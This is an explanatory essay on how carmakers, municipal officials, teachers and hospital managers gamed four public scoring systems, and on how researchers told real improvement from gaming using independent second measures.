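Governments sometimes make a scoring rule easier or harder to game, for example by publishing its formula, replacing a test or stopping people from grading exams at their own schools. To tell improvement from gaming, researchers need a second measure that the people being scored had no reason to target, as in the teacher trials.

Researchers have found such measures for the four public systems below. Officials chose the formulas and cut-offs in these systems, so none of them uses a learned classifier, a rule that an algorithm derives from data. The evidence is still relevant because an agent's best response depends on what the rule rewards and what each action costs, not on how the rule was made. It is less informative about rules that have hundreds of features or that the designer keeps refitting.

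| System | Improvement | Gaming | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| European car emissions tests | Build cars that burn less fuel | Prepare a car specially for the laboratory | Fuel that drivers buy |
| Colombia's poverty score | Find more families who are poor | Change families' recorded answers | Surveys with no benefits at stake |
| New York's Regents exams | Learn the material | Add marks to exams just below the pass mark | Centrally graded exams and later results |
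| English hospital waiting lists | Treat patients sooner | Take patients off the list | Records of admissions and deaths |

### Cars in the laboratory and on the road

Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on a car's fuel consumption rating. That year the EU announced a limit on the average carbon dioxide emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, which it began to enforce in 2012. No manufacturer met the limit when the EU announced it. If they had all left their cars unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Several countries also started to tax cars according to their ratings.

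The ratings came from tests in laboratories paid by the manufacturers, where a professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) describes how a manufacturer could get a better rating without building a better car. It could remove optional equipment, tape over the seams in the bodywork, take off the side mirrors, over-inflate the tyres and tune the engine for the exact speeds in the test. The rules did not expressly forbid modifying the test car.

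Reynaert and Sallee measured cars' fuel consumption on the road using records from a Dutch company that issues fuel cards to business drivers. The records cover 66 million fuel station visits by more than 250,000 drivers between 2004 and 2015. They show how much fuel the driver bought and the car's mileage, which the driver typed in. Cars built before 2007 used slightly more fuel than their ratings implied, and this gap was fairly stable. It then grew quickly, and cars from the 2014 model year used on average over 50% more fuel than their ratings implied. The pattern was similar for all manufacturers.

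Reynaert and Sallee conclude that about 65% of the improvement in ratings since the policy began was false. Most of the drivers had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. This would make the gap between rated and actual fuel use larger in every year, but it would not explain why the gap grew.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT, 2024), a research group, found almost the same figure in a separate comparison using reports from German drivers. Between 2009 and 2022, average official emissions fell from 146 to 118 grams per kilometre, while emissions on the road fell from 172 to 162. Road emissions therefore fell by only 10 grams, compared with 28 in the official figures, so about 64% of the official improvement did not occur on the road.

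The remaining third or so of the gain was real, although manufacturers might have achieved some of it without the policy. This mixture of real and false gains fits the case where gaming gets harder the more a manufacturer does it, since a car has only so many seams to tape. Manufacturers also have a reason to improve apart from the test, because buyers save money when a car really uses less fuel.

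Buyers can gain from gaming that fools them. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming let manufacturers meet the emissions limit more cheaply and charge lower prices. Buyers gained far more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing a car on false information. The simulations count only buyers' gains and losses, not the harm from the additional emissions.

### A new test for cars

In 2017 the EU introduced a new laboratory test that better represents ordinary driving. According to the European Commission, new cars registered since 2021 must also carry a meter that records fuel consumption, and national authorities must check the official values by testing cars already in use.

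The Commission's first results from the meters cover cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars emitted 23.7% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the test, and diesel cars 18.1% more, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. The data came from over 617,000 cars, and the gap was much larger for plug-in hybrids, as InsideEVs reported. Part of the gap comes from people driving faster and in worse weather than in the test, so growth in the gap is better evidence of gaming than its size in any one year.

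The new test narrowed the gap partly by giving higher ratings to the same cars. ICCT assumes a car rates 21% higher on the new test than on the old one. The average car from 2022 emitted 162 grams on the road. Its rating would have been 118 grams on the old test, a gap of 37%, and is about 143 grams on the new one, a gap of less than 14%. This narrowing involves no improvement in the car. The new test makes the information more accurate, but it encourages improvement only if it also makes gaming harder.

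The gap may be growing again. *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, an e-mc2.gr news article on the ICCT study, reports a gap in Germany of 8% for cars from 2018 and 14% for cars from 2022, both under the new test. These figures are based on data drivers chose to report, so they aren't directly comparable with the Commission's.

### A poverty score with a known cut-off

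Colombia's government used a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance and, later, benefits such as housing improvements and food for the elderly. Interviewers visited families at home and asked about their housing, utilities, education and income. A computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families qualified with a score of 47 or less.

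The government didn't want families to change anything, since the only honest way to qualify was to be poor. Some people reportedly hid possessions or borrowed children for the interview. But municipal officials ran the interviews and processed the answers, and a mayor's party could expect more votes if more residents qualified. Officials could increase that number by finding more poor families or by falsifying the answers.

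Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million urban residents interviewed by municipalities between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, many residents thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, far more people scored just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over the following years.

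The second measure comes from household surveys in 1993, 1997 and 2003, which contain enough information to calculate the same score but didn't affect anyone's benefits. None of them shows a jump at 47. Camacho and Conover also checked whether officials had become better at finding poor families. The balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods hardly changed, so this can't explain the jump in the official scores.

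The records contain more direct signs of cheating. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below the cut-off, compared with only half of respondents in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. When Camacho and Conover recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the scores on record, so the cheats had usually altered the answers rather than the scores themselves. They roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified.

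Releasing the formula made gaming easier because officials could now work out which answers would bring a family below 47. The release isn't a clean test of the theory, though, because residents were also learning that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which made a changed score worth more votes. The size of the reward does seem to matter. The jump was larger in municipalities with closer mayoral elections, but Camacho and Conover found this only in interviews from the six months before an election.

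In 2003 the government replaced the system with one that used a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and it restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Hardt and colleagues doubted that secrecy was a robust remedy. Camacho and Conover cite later research that found individuals manipulating the new system too.

### Exam marks just above the line

High-school students in New York State must pass the Regents Examinations in five core subjects to graduate. Most students needed 65 out of 100 to pass, though 55 was enough for a basic diploma that the state was phasing out. Until 2012, teachers graded the exams of students at their own school. Students could pass by learning more, but teachers could also help them pass by awarding an extra point on an essay.

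Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million exams that students in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, excluding scores near the pass marks, to estimate how many exams would have had each score near the marks if nobody had interfered. The actual numbers were lower than the estimates just below each pass mark and higher at or just above it. They estimate that teachers raised about 44% of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short, or about 6% of all scores. On the history exam, students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Tests for younger pupils, which the state graded centrally, show no such jump.

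The pattern of cheating suggests that teachers were less willing to raise a score when it took more changes. On the English exam, one extra essay mark usually added four points to the final score, so a student with 61 needed one more mark to pass and a student with 60 needed two. Dee and colleagues find that the scores are consistent with teachers being reluctant to make two changes. On a chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions, teachers still raised some scores, but significantly fewer than on similar exams.

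Teachers' own rewards don't explain the cheating, which was already common before the city and the federal government began to judge schools by their results. During a randomised trial that tied teachers' pay partly to Regents results, teachers raised 41% of the scores just below the cutoff in schools with the bonus and 44% in schools without it. Dee and colleagues think teachers most likely wanted to spare their students the consequences of failing. Removing the bonuses might therefore not have reduced the cheating.

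### What ended the cheating, and what students did next

Newspapers exposed the pattern in February 2011. In May the state told schools to stop re-scoring exams that fell just below the pass mark. The next year, some schools sent their exams to central locations, where teachers from other schools graded them, and by June 2013 every school in the city did so. The table shows the share of scores just below 65 that teachers raised.

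| June exams | Schools that began central grading in 2012 | Other schools | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% | Nothing yet |
| 2011 | 17% | 13% | No re-scoring |
| 2012 | 0.4% | 12% | Central grading in the first group |
| 2013 | About 0% | About 0% | Central grading everywhere |

The ban on re-scoring removed most of the cheating, and central grading removed the rest. The 2012 figures are good evidence for the effect of central grading because, as far as Dee and colleagues could tell, the two groups of schools differed only in who graded the exams. The researchers can't say whether central grading would have been enough without the ban, since no school tried it alone.

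The reform also shows what happens to people when someone takes away an easy way to pass. Dee and colleagues compared students close to the pass mark with students safely above it, before and after 2011. They estimate what became of the students whose scores teachers would once have raised:

- About 50% took the exam again, passed within two years and graduated with an ordinary diploma.
- About 23% never passed, but would not have graduated anyway.
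- About 17% did not graduate, but would have done if a teacher had raised their score.
- About 10% passed later and went on to take the courses for an advanced diploma, which they would otherwise have skipped.

The last figure is imprecise, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Still, many students improved. Without a teacher's help, students in this group became more likely to score at least 75 within two years, which is well above the score they needed. Others gave up, as some applicants did when the employer audited the job test. The comparison is inexact because teachers did the gaming in New York, and the students may not have known about it.

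### Shorter waits in English hospitals

In 2000 the English government set a maximum wait for non-emergency hospital treatment of 18 months by March 2001, falling in steps to 6 months by December 2005. Under this policy, which critics called "targets and terror", the government published each hospital's results, could dismiss the managers of hospitals that did badly, and gave successful hospitals more freedom.

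Managers could meet the target by treating more patients. They could also suspend patients from the list as not ready for treatment, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or remove them altogether. Either step could be legitimate, for example if a patient was too ill for surgery or had already been treated elsewhere.

Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, compared England with Scotland, which had the same health policy until 1999 but did not adopt the new regime. They used hospital records to measure the time from the decision to admit a patient to the admission. Suspending a patient would help a hospital meet its target but would not shorten the wait measured this way. Relative to Scotland, the average wait in England fell by 13 days, and the wait that only a tenth of patients exceeded fell by 55 days.

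Much of this difference comes from longer waits in Scotland. Propper and colleagues estimate that the average wait fell by 4 to 5 days in England and rose by about 8 days in Scotland. The 13-day effect therefore depends on the assumption that English waits would otherwise have followed the Scottish pattern. They support this assumption with evidence that waits in the two countries followed similar trends before the policy, and that waits in Wales and Northern Ireland later changed much as they did in Scotland.

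Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009), in *Naming & Shaming*, compared England and Wales, which differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that missed their targets. Propper and colleagues report that an earlier version of the study also found the English regime reduced waits.

### Looking for gaming in the hospitals

Propper and colleagues checked several ways hospitals might have cut waits at patients' expense. Non-emergency admissions rose by 11% relative to Scotland, so hospitals had not simply treated fewer people. There was no effect on emergency admissions or the length of hospital stays. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, both overall and among heart-attack patients. Hospitals also classified more admissions as "planned", a category outside the target, but the increase began before the policy and was no greater in hospitals under more pressure.

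They did find signs of gaming in suspensions and removals. Scotland had no comparable data, so they compared English hospitals with each other. They measured the pressure on a hospital by the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit unless treated in the next three months. When this share rose by one percentage point, admissions rose by just under 1%, suspensions by about 2% and removals by nearly 3%.

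Hospitals under high pressure had a share about 10 percentage points higher than hospitals under low pressure. By these estimates, the difference led to about 400 more admissions, 180 more removals and 70 more suspensions per hospital each quarter. Real treatment was therefore the largest response, but removals and suspensions were not trivial.

Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals and suspensions were either better management of the lists or too few to affect patients' health overall. They acknowledge that their measures of health are crude and cover only patients whom hospitals treated. This gap is important because a patient whom a hospital wrongly removed from its list may have received no treatment there and so would not appear in the figures.

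Hospitals may have improved more than carmakers for several reasons. Propper and colleagues suggest that staff already agreed that long waits were a problem, so the target gave them a shared purpose. The government had also announced the falling limits years ahead, which made it worthwhile to reorganise instead of looking for a quick fix. As in the sequences of tests where improvement is worthwhile because it lasts, a patient who has had an operation leaves the list for good, while a suspended patient eventually comes back. Hospitals also received extra money during these years, which would have made it easier to treat more patients, but the estimated fall in waits remained after Propper and colleagues allowed for differences in spending and staffing.

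### Remedies, costs and hidden gaming

In all four systems, people with a stake in the result helped produce the measurement. Carmakers prepared the cars, municipal officials processed the interviews, teachers graded exams from their own schools, and hospital managers helped decide which patients counted. An applicant who games the job test has to memorise some answers. Gaming may take less effort for someone who can record a better result directly, so these cases could overstate how much people would game a test that the designer runs.

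The remedies mostly changed who did the measuring or how. New York kept its pass mark at 65 but brought in outside graders, which made gaming harder. The EU combined a new test with inspections of cars in use, and Colombia combined a new formula with secrecy. England comes closest to classifier design because it relied on a series of increasingly strict cut-offs, but it also added sanctions for managers and more money for hospitals. The EU, Colombia and England each introduced several measures together, so only New York's gradual change to central grading lets researchers isolate the effect of a single measure.

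Nobody measured what improvement or gaming cost in any of these systems. Camacho and Conover use local newspaper circulation and the number of community organisations as rough indicators of how risky it was for officials to cheat. The jump at the cut-off was slightly smaller where these were higher. Otherwise, the main evidence that gaming was cheaper is that people chose it, which can't also be used to test the theory that people choose whatever is cheaper.

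Some gaming would escape all of these methods. A jump at a cut-off reveals only the cheating that moves people across it. If New York's teachers had added two points to every exam, there would have been no jump, and Dee and colleagues would have found nothing. Similarly, Reynaert and Sallee can detect growth in the gap between test and road results, but not tricks that manufacturers were already using before 2007.

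The second measure also works only while nobody has a reason to manipulate it. European regulators plan to use the fuel meters to stop the gap from growing, and ICCT expects they could have a mechanism in place by 2027. The meters have already supplied data on about 8 million cars, according to ICCT's *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (2026). Taping over seams in the laboratory would not change the meters' readings. But once those readings affect what manufacturers must pay, manufacturers will have a reason to influence them too, and researchers may need another independent measure to detect this.
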